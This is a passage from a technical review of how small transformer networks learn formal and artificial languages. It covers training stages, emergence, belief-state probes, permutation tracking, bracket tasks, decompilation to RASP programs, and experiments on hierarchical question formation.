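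Edelman and colleagues compared the network's predictions throughout training with three simple strategies. The network began by giving all symbols equal probability. It then based its predictions on how often each symbol appeared in the sequence, and stayed with this strategy for a while before switching rapidly to one based on how often each pair of symbols appeared. At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the table.

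The intermediate stage may slow learning down. Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that symbol frequencies were no longer useful. For example, if a two-symbol chain switches with the same probability in both directions, both symbols are equally common whatever that probability is. Networks trained on the changed data learned to use pairs faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. An easy partial solution can therefore delay the full one, which is surprising if one thinks of the stages as building on each other.

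Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues had found a different learning order in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). As Edelman and colleagues describe the task, all sequences came from the same Markov chain, except that certain trigger symbols were each followed by the same symbol throughout a sequence. For example, q might always be followed by m in one sequence and by t in another. The network had to learn the chain's pair frequencies in its weights and also copy the symbol that had followed a trigger earlier in the sequence. It learned the pair frequencies before it formed the induction head for copying. In Edelman's task, pair frequencies came last because the network could get them only from the prompt.

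*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a paper on longer patterns, offers an explanation for the pauses. Its central claim is that sub-n-grams are near-stationary points. A sub-n-gram is a predictor that uses fewer preceding symbols than the source does. If the next symbol depends on the last two, for example, the sub-n-grams use only the last one or none. At a near-stationary point, the loss is almost flat in every direction. Gradient descent takes smaller steps where the slope is smaller, so a network near such a point will stay there for a long time before its loss falls further. Unlike a local minimum, a near-stationary point need not trap the network permanently. The claim explains why a network stays at a partial solution but not, by itself, why it gets there.

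The two-layer induction head suggests how such a flat region can arise. In the construction above, what the first layer copies makes no difference if the second layer attends to all positions equally, and searching for the previous symbols is of little use until the first layer has copied them. Each layer is therefore useful only once the other has partly formed, which fits Edelman and colleagues' finding that the training signal for the first layer depends on how close the second is to its correct weights.

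### Attention that lags behind the output layer

A similar dependence appears within a single layer. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026), a one-layer transformer had to report whether a string contained a particular symbol, s, which it had to identify from labelled examples. The network computes

output = (average of the output weights of the symbols, weighted by attention) − 1,

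and should give +1 if s is present and −1 if it is not. The ideal solution gives s an output weight of 2 and every other symbol 0, and puts all attention on s whenever it occurs.

The model needs both suitable output weights and non-uniform attention. With the ideal output weights but uniform attention, the string x y s y gives 2/4 − 1 = −0.5, so the model wrongly classifies s as absent. But attention can't improve until the output weights differ. While they are equal, every weighted average of them is the same, so the training signal for attention is exactly zero.

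When all weights trained together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights began to separate first. Attention started to move noticeably at step 31 and was almost fully on the target by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar then trained the parts separately to see whether the order mattered. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 random starts.

| Order of training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
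| Attention only | 50 |
| Output weights only | 86 |
| One attention step, then output weights | 76 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output weights | 100 |

The last order can provably bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every target symbol. Starting from uniform attention, taking one attention step and then training the output always leaves a substantial error for at least one target symbol.

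Attention also lagged behind the output weights in most of the other tasks Han and Ghoshdastidar tried, including a simplified version of Bietti's. The partial exception was Even Pairs, in which the output weights led only briefly and attention finished first. When the string had to contain both of two target symbols, training all the weights together gave 99 per cent accuracy, and attention still lagged. Training the output weights first brought no advantage on this task. Training output, then attention, then output again reached 93 per cent, and training attention alone reached 94 per cent. This network had four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the random starting weights of some heads already favoured a target symbol, so attention had a signal from the beginning. The order of training may therefore matter less in networks with many heads. Their proofs cover only a simplified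 one-layer network.

### Percolation and sudden improvement

Researchers often use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly as a network gets larger or trains on more data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2025) proposes a stricter definition, in which several tasks must improve abruptly at the same time, and must do so when the network learns a regularity they share.

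One artificial language had two kinds of regularity. A probabilistic grammar generated sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective subject adverb verb". A second set of rules, called type constraints, determined which words could go together. For example, a man could walk and be tall, but a telephone could do neither. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into 10 classes, and each entity had a random 15 per cent of the properties valid for its class. The network trained on newly generated examples, of which 80 per cent were ordinary sentences. In the rest, it had to put scrambled sentences in order or write a sentence that used certain words.

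Learning had three phases. The network produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never combining verbs with suitable subjects and objects to doing so perfectly, and shortly afterwards it improved suddenly at both other tasks. After roughly 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptive properties, such as "tall". Its accuracy at this rose from slightly above 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 10 classes, to between 30 and 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculated that a network that had only memorised the pairs in its training data could score at most about 20 per cent, so it must have inferred pairs it had never seen.

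The proposed explanation for this last phase starts by linking an entity to a property whenever the two occur together in training. Suppose the data contain "man–tall", "man–stoic" and "lawyer–stoic". The path from "lawyer" through "stoic" and "man" to "tall" suggests that a lawyer can also be tall. With few links, the words form many small, separate groups, and the model can infer very little. As links are added at random, most of the groups suddenly begin to merge into one large cluster. Physicists call this percolation, after the way a liquid finds a path through a porous material.

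For E entities and K properties, the large cluster begins to form when about √(E·K) links are present. A class with 100 entities and 400 properties has 40,000 possible pairs, but the threshold is only about 200. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the threshold to about 400. If the number of links grows in proportion to training time, the time until the transition should grow with the square root of the number of properties.

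Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying the number of descriptive properties. When they divided training time by the square root of that number, the transitions for descriptive properties lined up, as predicted. Grammar and verbs were unaffected, as expected if the network learned them independently. But the time of the transition for unscrambling descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold. The researchers cannot yet explain this.

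The theory predicts how the transition point scales but not when the network reaches it during training. For one class in the main experiment, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the formula gives a threshold of about 400 links, or 0.25 per cent of the possible pairs. The language contained 15 per cent of the possible pairs. When the network crosses the threshold depends on how many examples it needs to learn a link, which the theory does not specify. The square-root result supports the percolation account, but other mechanisms could in principle produce the same scaling.

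### Abstract categories first

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) asked whether networks begin with general categories or specific ones. Some theories of child language hold that children first learn how to use particular words, such as "kick", and only later form a general pattern for verbs with objects. Others hold that learners start with broad categories and then correct the mistakes these cause.

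Each sentence in the artificial language contains one word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Each category has 40 words. P and Q are each divided into halves and then into quarters. The quarters must match, so a word from the first quarter of P can only precede one from the first quarter of Q. An extra word at the beginning or end prevents the network from relying on fixed positions. The network is tiny, with one layer, one attention head and vectors of four numbers.

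The network learned the broadest categories first. In one run, the vectors for P and Q words had formed two separate groups by step 24,000. The halves were distinct by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. Before it learned the finer categories, the network made systematic mistakes. At step 15,000 in one example, the 40 words it ranked highest after a P word were exactly the 40 Q words, but their order did not reflect the quarters. It had never seen most of these combinations, yet it ranked some of them above combinations that did occur.

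Wang and colleagues found the same order on average across 100 networks, measured by the total probability that each network gave to the correct category, half and quarter. A quarter is part of a half, which is part of a category, so the probability of the quarter can never exceed that of the category, whatever the network learns first. The evidence for the order is therefore the delay between the curves, because all three would have risen together if a network had learned the quarters first.

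Wang and colleagues also say they are certain that large language models do not begin by learning how fragments combine into words. An experiment with a one-layer network and five-word sentences cannot establish this. The network represented each word with only four numbers, which may have left little room for fine distinctions early in training, and they did not test larger networks.

### Simple first and abstract first

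The finding that networks learn "abstract" categories before specific ones is consistent with the finding that they learn simple patterns first, if "simple" means treating more contexts alike. A network that predicts from symbol frequencies treats every context the same, and when it later learns to use pairs, it distinguishes contexts by their last symbol. Similarly, a network that has learned only the category P treats all P words the same, and it later distinguishes the halves and quarters.

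The loss also favours this order. In Wang's language, learning that a Q word comes next reduces the possibilities from 170 words to 40, which saves about 2.1 bits. The network can then narrow those 40 to the correct half and then the correct quarter, but each step saves only 1 bit and requires more information from the context.

Networks do not always learn coarse patterns before fine ones. In the percolation study, the network learned individual pairs of entities and properties before it generalised to whole classes. These classes were harder to detect than those in Wang's study, because the evidence for them lay in chains of overlapping pairs, whereas Wang's network saw almost every valid combination of words. The percolation network was also much larger and had more room to memorise. A rule with a short description is not necessarily easy to learn either. Bietti's networks learned a table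 of pair frequencies before they learned the shorter instruction "copy what followed last time".

### Reading a training curve

A flat stretch in a training curve does not show whether the network has stopped learning. On the chain with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, a one-layer network with tied weights and a two-layer network both level off at 0.666 nats, but one stays there while the other later drops to 0.619. In a synthetic task like this, researchers can calculate the loss of each partial solution and compare it with the curve. Edelman and colleagues compare the network's predictions with those of each partial solution, which gives stronger evidence because two different strategies can have the same loss.

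How sudden an improvement looks depends partly on the measure. Suppose a network has to put ten words in order and gets each one right independently with the same probability. As this probability rises from 0.7 to 0.97, the share of perfect sentences rises from 3 to 74 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently emergent abilities are artefacts of measures that give no credit for partial success. Accuracy can also stay flat while the loss keeps falling. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiment, accuracy reached 100 per cent after one output step and one attention step, but further training cut the loss from 0.47 to about 0.00001.

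Lubana and colleagues tracked accuracy per word as well as for whole sentences, and the loss also dropped at the transitions, so the choice of measure cannot explain all of the jumps they found. In a 2024 version of the paper, they add that a smoother measure is not always better. For example, if the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 are equally wrong by the average distance between digits, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

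The phases in Lubana's network also differ from grokking, in which a network improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training set. Grokking can happen with English-like syntax. It requires a fixed training set that the network sees repeatedly, but Lubana's network hardly ever saw the same example twice.

Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If 100 networks each change abruptly at a different time, their average performance rises smoothly. The same happens in a single network when its loss combines many tasks learned at different times. In the percolation study, the drop in loss was clear for individual tasks but looked smoother in the total.

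## What is found inside the trained models

Edelman and colleagues identified the stages of training by comparing a network's predictions with those of simple strategies. But two networks can make the same predictions through different computations, and telling these apart requires examining the activations and weights. This is easier with a small formal or artificial language, because the rule that generates the data determines what information is needed to predict well at every position.

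### Probes, attention and interventions

Most probes, the small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, are linear, so they can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results. A more powerful probe might compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, the activations of an untrained network usually still contain the input in scrambled form, and a large enough probe could learn to count brackets from them. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network as a baseline. If the probe does much better on the trained network, the trained network's activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but later layers may still not use it.

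Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not what it takes from them or whether that affects the output. In an induction head, for example, the second layer's attention can't be understood without knowing what the first layer has copied.

An intervention tests whether the output depends on particular activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from one run into the other. For example, the next closing bracket must be `]` after the string `([()` and `)` after the string `((()`. If the researcher copies the activations at the second position of some middle layer from the first run into the second, and the network's prediction changes from `)` to `]`, then the prediction depends on information held at that position in that layer.

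A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because the network may have moved the information to another position in an earlier layer or may hold a second copy elsewhere. A patch can also create a combination of activations that no real input would produce, so the result may not reflect how the network normally works.

### Phrases in a context-free grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used probes and attention patterns to study networks trained on context-free grammars. Their grammars have seven levels. The top level is a single root symbol, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below. The bottom level is the string that the network reads. In the harder grammars, every level below the root uses only three distinct symbols, which at the bottom level are the digits 1, 2 and 3.

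With so few symbols, short sequences are ambiguous. In one grammar, "12" is a complete phrase of one type but also the beginning of "121", a phrase of another type. A reader may need a long context to decide between them. In the hardest grammar, half of the strings are longer than 247 digits, and a random string of that length is almost never valid.

The textbook method for parsing such strings is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The algorithm records which symbols could have generated each stretch of the string. Suppose a rule expands A into B and C. If positions 1 to 5 can form a B and positions 6 to 9 can form a C, then positions 1 to 9 can form an A. The algorithm works up from short stretches to the whole string in this way.

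The networks used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and were trained on 4.9 billion symbols of freshly generated strings. Given the first 50 digits of a new string, they could usually complete it without breaking the grammar's rules. On the hardest grammar, the KL divergence per digit was 0.00455 for the original design, which encodes absolute positions, and 0.00043 for a version that encodes the distance between positions. Over a string of 250 digits, the totals are about 1.1 and 0.1.

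Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to identify the phrase containing each digit at each level of the grammar. The table gives the accuracies for the hardest grammar.

| Network (accuracy in %) | Level 6 (smallest phrases) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (largest phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
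| Fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Encoder trained to fill in hidden digits | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The networks never received phrase labels, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks is good evidence that training produced this information. The encoder did worse on the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually fill in a hidden digit from the twenty or so digits around it, without working out the structure of the whole string.

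A second set of probes predicted where phrases end. For the largest phrases, the probe was right at 99.8 per cent of positions in the distance-based network, but also at 99.4 per cent in the untrained one. Large phrases end so rarely that a probe can score highly by almost always predicting "no". The level 5 result is much more informative, at 98.8 per cent for the distance-based network and 85.6 per cent for the untrained one.

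The probes in the table could use activations from the whole string. They needed the later digits because the first digit of a phrase is often not enough to identify it. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried probes that read only the activations at the end of a phrase and right next to it. These probes still identified the phrase accurately in networks trained to predict the next digit.

The attention patterns fit this arrangement. Attention depended mostly on distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance to see what else influenced it. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring phrases. In the example above, a network that stores each phrase at its end would have to combine information at positions 5 and 9, so position 9 would need to attend to position 5. They conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, but do not claim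 to have identified a particular version of the algorithm, since it can be implemented in exponentially many ways.

The network with fixed attention complicates this conclusion, because it encodes the phrases even though it cannot attend specifically to their ends. Each of its heads averages over a set number of preceding digits, whatever the digits are. The probes still identified phrases in it about as well as in the distance-based network, and its divergence of 0.00112 was a quarter of the original design's. The journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), describes uniform attention as surprisingly effective. Attention between phrase ends may well help, since the distance-based network had the lowest divergence of all.

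### An observer's beliefs about a hidden process

The hidden structure is a tree in a context-free grammar and the current state in a probabilistic automaton. Someone who sees only the automaton's symbols often cannot be sure of its current state. At best, they can give each state a probability and update these probabilities after every symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer's activations contain these probabilities, which they call a belief state.

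Their introductory example is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. It has three states, "zero", "one" and "random", named here after what the process writes next. If x is the symbol that appears, the update rule is

new belief in state j = Σ (old belief in state i) × P(x and move to j | i) / P(x), summing over i.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and then sees a 1. The process cannot have been in "zero". It always writes a 1 in "one", which contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and writes a 1 half the time in "random", which contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total probability of seeing a 1 is therefore 1/2, and dividing by it gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in "one" and 1/3 that it was in "random". The process has since moved from "one" to "random" or from "random" to "zero", so the new beliefs are 2/3 in "random" and 1/3 in "zero". The table continues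 the calculation for one more symbol.

| Seen so far | Belief in "zero" | Belief in "one" | Belief in "random" | Probability that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

An observer who sees 01 instead of 10 knows that the process is in the "random" state, and also expects a 1 next with probability 1/2. The two observers make the same prediction about the next symbol but different predictions about the one after it. If the next symbol is 0, the observer who saw 10 knows that a 1 will follow, while the one who saw 01 knows that another 0 will.

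It is not obvious whether a transformer should keep such beliefs distinct. A recurrent network has to, because it will need the distinction later and can carry it forward only in its memory, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier symbols at every position. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are less clear for transformers.

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The researchers' first experiment used a process called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on symbols from this process, then fitted a linear probe to predict the correct beliefs from the 64 activations at each position of the last layer. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

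A probe that fits 64 numbers to a picture might produce the picture by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It was still visible when they fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the probe put all the points in the centre of the triangle.

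Even so, the fractal does not show that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. In Mess3, distances between beliefs correspond closely to distances between next-symbol predictions, so activations that carried only the predictions might look much the same. The second experiment separated beliefs from predictions by using a process that generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol.

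In this experiment, the distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. R² is the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship explains, so 1 would be a perfect match. The network therefore kept distinctions that predicting the next symbol does not require. However, the probe recovered the beliefs only when it received the activations from all layers at once, which also gave it many more numbers to combine.

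Shai and colleagues cite two follow-up studies from a research hackathon in June 2024. One found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on these processes. The other showed that a transformer with hand-chosen weights could predict the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce the linear layout, but perfect prediction does not require it.

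The experiments show that belief states are present in the network, but not how the network computes them. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it carries out anything like the update rule above. The processes they studied had only three to five states and two or three symbols. A process as complex as natural language would have far more states than a network has activations, so a network could represent beliefs about it only in compressed form.

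### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Research on state tracking relied more on interventions. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found two algorithms in language models that had learned to compose permutations, as in following shuffled cups.

The first, which they call the associative algorithm, combines neighbouring permutations in pairs, much like the construction that Liu and colleagues had proved possible.

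The second starts by working out whether the final arrangement is even or odd. A permutation is even if it takes an even number of swaps to produce, and odd if it takes an odd number. With three cups that start as ABC, the arrangements ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. The model only has to compute whether the sequence contains an even or odd number of odd permutations. This is the PARITY task, which a transformer can do in a fixed number of layers. The answer rules out half the possible arrangements, or 60 out of 120 with five cups. The model then finds the right one among the rest by combining the remaining information in pairs.

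Both algorithms give the right arrangement, so Li, Guo and Andreas told them apart by patching. They ran a model on an original sequence and an altered one, copied activations from the original run into the altered run, and checked how often this restored the original answer. Repeating this for different layers and positions shows where the information needed for the answer is at each stage.

In a model that uses parity, parity reaches the end of the sequence within a few layers, while the other information takes longer. Some patches therefore restore only the other information. Such a patch restores the answer when the original and altered sequences have the same final parity, but fails when their parities differ. Averaged over both kinds of pair, accuracy recovers by about 50 per cent in the region of the network where patches have this partial effect, and by 100 per cent where they restore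 both pieces of information. The associative algorithm does not treat parity separately, so it should not produce a region with 50 per cent recovery.

An average of 50 per cent could have many causes, but it is difficult to explain why patches work for pairs with matching parity and fail for the others unless the model handles parity separately. The researchers could compare the two kinds of pairs because the task gave them the exact parity of every sequence. They could not have inferred the result from the task alone, since they knew of no earlier proposal to compose permutations in this way. Because transformers are so poor at extending PARITY to longer strings, models that use the second algorithm should have more trouble with long sequences.

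### Many solutions to one bracket task

Transformers may be able to solve the same task in many different ways. Wen and colleagues found that attention patterns on bracket strings differed between random starts nearly as much as they would by chance. They also used proofs to explain how such different patterns can all work.

Wen and colleagues considered two-layer networks in which the first layer supplies the type and depth of each bracket. A completed pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so it should not affect the second layer's prediction. Inserting more copies of () into a string leaves the correct prediction unchanged, but if the contributions of ( and ) to the attention output did not cancel, their total would grow with every copy until it outweighed everything else. They proved that, under mild conditions, a network of this kind can predict optimally at every length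 only if the contributions of matching brackets cancel.

With uniform attention, the network can easily achieve balance by using opposite vectors for an opening bracket and its partner. After ([], the contributions of [ and ] cancel, leaving only that of (, so the network can predict that the next closing bracket must be ). A head that gives each opening bracket three times the weight of its partner also works if the partner's vector is three times as long. The ratio of the two weights only has to stay the same whichever closing bracket the head attends from. A huge variety of attention patterns meet this condition, and many of them look nothing like a stack.

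Balance predicts performance better than resemblance to a stack does. Networks with more balanced attention did better on new strings, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training also improved performance on longer strings. Whether a pair balances depends on both the attention weights and the vectors, so a picture of the attention weights alone is not enough to judge it.

Inspecting a single weight matrix is also unreliable. Wen and colleagues proved that any transformer can be approximated by deleting weights from a larger transformer with random weights. The remaining weights in each matrix are still random, even though the whole network performs the task.

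This matters for the grammar study, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once. The tendency to attend between phrase ends appeared on several grammars, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but their experiments do not show how much it varies between random starts. The criticism applies less to the belief-state result, because Shai and colleagues predicted the geometry in advance and tested whole layers instead of selecting individual heads.

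Wen and colleagues say that their results do not contradict research that traces the full circuit of a particular network, and they do not conclude that trained networks are impossible to understand. Interventions can also help, since patching a component tests whether it affects the output, whatever its attention pattern looks like. Patching does not reveal the whole algorithm, and the next step is to write that algorithm down.

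### Turning networks into programs

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for automatically translating trained transformers into RASP programs. RASP is a family of small programming languages, including C-RASP, whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. In the version they used, a program can select positions, average information from them, transform the result at each position and turn it into a prediction.

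The method first rewrites the entire network as a program. Each route that information can take through the layers becomes a separate variable, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network with four heads became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, the component that rescales each vector.

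Next, the method removes parts of the program that hardly affect the output. It does this through a large set of interventions, using trainable switches that determine which connections to keep. Finally, it tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "select the positions whose symbol matches the current one". Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines, which count how often each symbol occurs and predict the most common one.

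The researchers trained small networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 51 to 150. They counted decompilation as successful if a program gave the same answer as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

| Type of task | Networks extended to longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Networks did not extend | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
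| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method recovered an induction head for copying a string in which no symbol repeats. It found a program for sorting numbers that attends to the smallest number larger than the current one. In the list 10, 15, 4, 9, for example, 4 leads to 9 and 9 leads to 10.

The shortest bracket program was for one kind of bracket with a maximum depth of four. It takes a uniform average over the string, including a special starting symbol, and then allows

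- an opening bracket if (openings − closings) < 4 × (starting symbols);
- a closing bracket if openings > closings;
- the end of the string if openings = closings.

After `((()`, the average contains 3/5 opening brackets, 1/5 closing brackets and 1/5 starting symbols. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another opening bracket is allowed. After `((((`, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference is now 4/5, so another opening bracket is not allowed. The starting symbol's share provides information about length, which Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks lacked when they had no position encoding.

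These programs support the point that one task can have several solutions. The programs extracted for maximum depths of 2 and 12 gave opening and closing brackets different weights and corrected for this later, which the balance condition permits. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found two quite different programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One uses a feed-forward network to combine three neighbouring symbols into a single record, while the other uses only attention. Decompiling a network shows which solution it uses, although networks trained from different random starts often gave similar programs.

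A failed decompilation is harder to interpret. The researchers argue that the method fails on networks that do not extend to longer strings because these networks probably rely on rules of thumb that no short program can capture. This is plausible and fits the contrast in the table. But the method also failed on five languages for which the networks did extend to longer strings. Either it missed short programs in those networks, or the networks handled longer strings without one. For the language with a maximum bracket depth of three, the cause was technical, because no fixed linear operation could replace the network's layer normalisation.

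A program that meets the 90 per cent standard can still disagree with the network on one input in ten. The researchers measured agreement on random strings, which can miss rare but systematic errors, as Liu and colleagues' flip-flop experiments showed. The method has been tried only on small networks trained on one task each. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that any simple program could describe a whole language model, but think that parts of one might correspond to programs for particular tasks.

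### What a known rule can confirm

As in Jumelet and Zuidema's experiments, a known rule guarantees that the labels for a probe are correct. But the rule describes the data, and many different computations can follow it. The hand-built transformer predicted perfectly without linearly representing the beliefs specified by the theory of optimal prediction. The bracket rule suggests a stack, but uniform attention also works. Knowing the rule makes it easy to notice when an internal pattern resembles the textbook algorithm, but the resemblance alone is only a reason to investigate further.

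Testing the interpretation requires a case where its predictions differ from those of its rivals. Patching pairs of permutation sequences with equal and unequal parity provided one. Correct answers on ordinary inputs are much weaker evidence, because every correct algorithm gives them. Even the 90 per cent standard for decompiled programs has this weakness, because if a network is nearly always right, any correct program will match it, including one that works quite differently. The better reason to trust a decompiled program is that it comes from the network's own weights. Reproducing the network's unusual mistakes would be stronger evidence than reproducing its correct answers, because it would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

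Researchers can also test interpretation methods on networks whose algorithm they know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, and several teams have since tried to recover the programs from such networks. The researchers know the network's computation as well as the rule behind the data, so they can check whether an interpretation is right. A method that passes this test may still fail on trained networks, because training doesn't necessarily arrange the weights as neatly as Tracr does.

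## Artificial and altered human languages

Tests with brackets and parity isolate a single ability, but linguists are more interested in rules that people learn. Some researchers therefore generate simple English-like sentences from a small grammar, or alter real English text by a fixed procedure. Many of these experiments bear on an old dispute about whether a learner needs built-in knowledge of grammar.

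### The question-formation test

English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "can") to the front. "The birds do see the cat that doesn't purr" becomes "Do the birds see the cat that doesn't purr?" A learner who has seen only sentences like this could have picked up either of two rules, because both move "do" here. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary, the one that belongs to the main verb.

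The rules give different results when a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The birds that don't sing do fly":

| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | don't | Don't the birds that sing do fly? |
| Move the main auxiliary | do | Do the birds that don't sing fly? |

Noam Chomsky argued that humans must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because all children learn it even though they rarely hear questions of this second type. Linguists still disagree about how rare such questions are and what else could explain the children's choice.

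*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) tested neural networks in the same situation, using sentences generated from a grammar with 75 words. The network read a statement and either copied it or turned it into a question, depending on a final symbol. Statements with a clause attached to the subject appeared in training only as sentences to copy, so every training question fitted both rules. McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of the held-out questions, because the networks often garbled the rest. In the example above, "Do" would indicate the hierarchical rule and "Don't" the linear one.

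The experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers, and most of the networks learned the linear rule. Small design choices had large and erratic effects. One type of network scored 78 per cent with one kind of attention and 17 per cent with another. Scores for a second type ranged from 17 to 90 per cent depending on the random start.

In a second task, the networks put past-tense sentences into the present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", which agrees with the subject, and the linear rule gives "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun. Every network that read the words in sequence and had mastered the ordinary test made the verb agree with the nearest noun. The only design that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence and used the tree to structure its computation. It scored 99 and 94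 per cent on the two tasks, but only 5 and 7 per cent when McCoy and colleagues gave it incorrect trees. They concluded that human-like generalisation may require grammatical structure in the architecture, at least for a learner that has only text.

Transformers did even worse at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer transformers on the question task, and the median score on held-out questions was 0.03 per cent, the lowest of any architecture they tried. They concluded that transformers do well on tests of English grammar because of their massive training sets, not any bias towards grammatical structure.

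### Training time and training objective

Petty and Frank used performance on familiar sentence types to decide when to stop training. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps. Their networks learned the familiar types early and then slowly switched to the hierarchical rule. The average score on held-out questions was below 40 per cent at the point where earlier researchers would have stopped, but reached about 80 per cent with longer training. Several networks were nearly perfect.

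Depth also mattered: among networks with 2 to 10 layers, those of medium depth succeeded most often. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each network did. Networks of the best depth scored highest on this measure, but weight size and concentration of attention did not distinguish them.

Murty's networks also had a different training objective, so longer training may not fully explain their results. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives with the same long training. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. In sequence-to-sequence training, which Petty and Frank had used, it reads the statement and learns to predict only the question. Across five tasks, including German questions and passive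 sentences, only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. On English questions, networks trained this way averaged about 75 per cent over five random starts, and some reached 100.

Ahuja and colleagues then trained a type of recurrent network that McCoy had used, this time as a language model. It learned the hierarchical rule without any trees, so McCoy's earlier conclusion about architecture depended on the training objective.

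A single network can contain both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so the average of 75 per cent does not mean that a network has partly learned one of them. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training, when it got 30 per cent of the held-out questions right, and searched for subsets of its attention heads that could do the task alone. One subset followed the hierarchical rule and got all the held-out questions right, while another followed the linear rule and got them all wrong. Both handled familiar sentences almost perfectly. In most of the networks they examined, the linear rule remained even after the network's overall behaviour had become mostly hierarchical. When they added 10,000 examples consistent only with the hierarchical rule, they no longer found a subset that followed the linear one.

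### The sentences that decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that whether networks learned the hierarchical rule depended on the statements they were trained to copy. They kept the questions the same and changed only these statements, training 50 networks on each version. In a centre-embedded statement, a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The birds that don't sing do fly". In a right-branching statement, any extra clause comes at the end. All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the statements were centre-embedded, but networks strongly favoured it when all of them were.

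To predict "do" rather than "does" after "The birds that don't sing", a language model must connect the verb to a subject on the other side of a clause. Qin and colleagues point out that word pairs are enough to predict the verb in right-branching sentences, but centre-embedded clauses vary in length, and a tree describes them more compactly.

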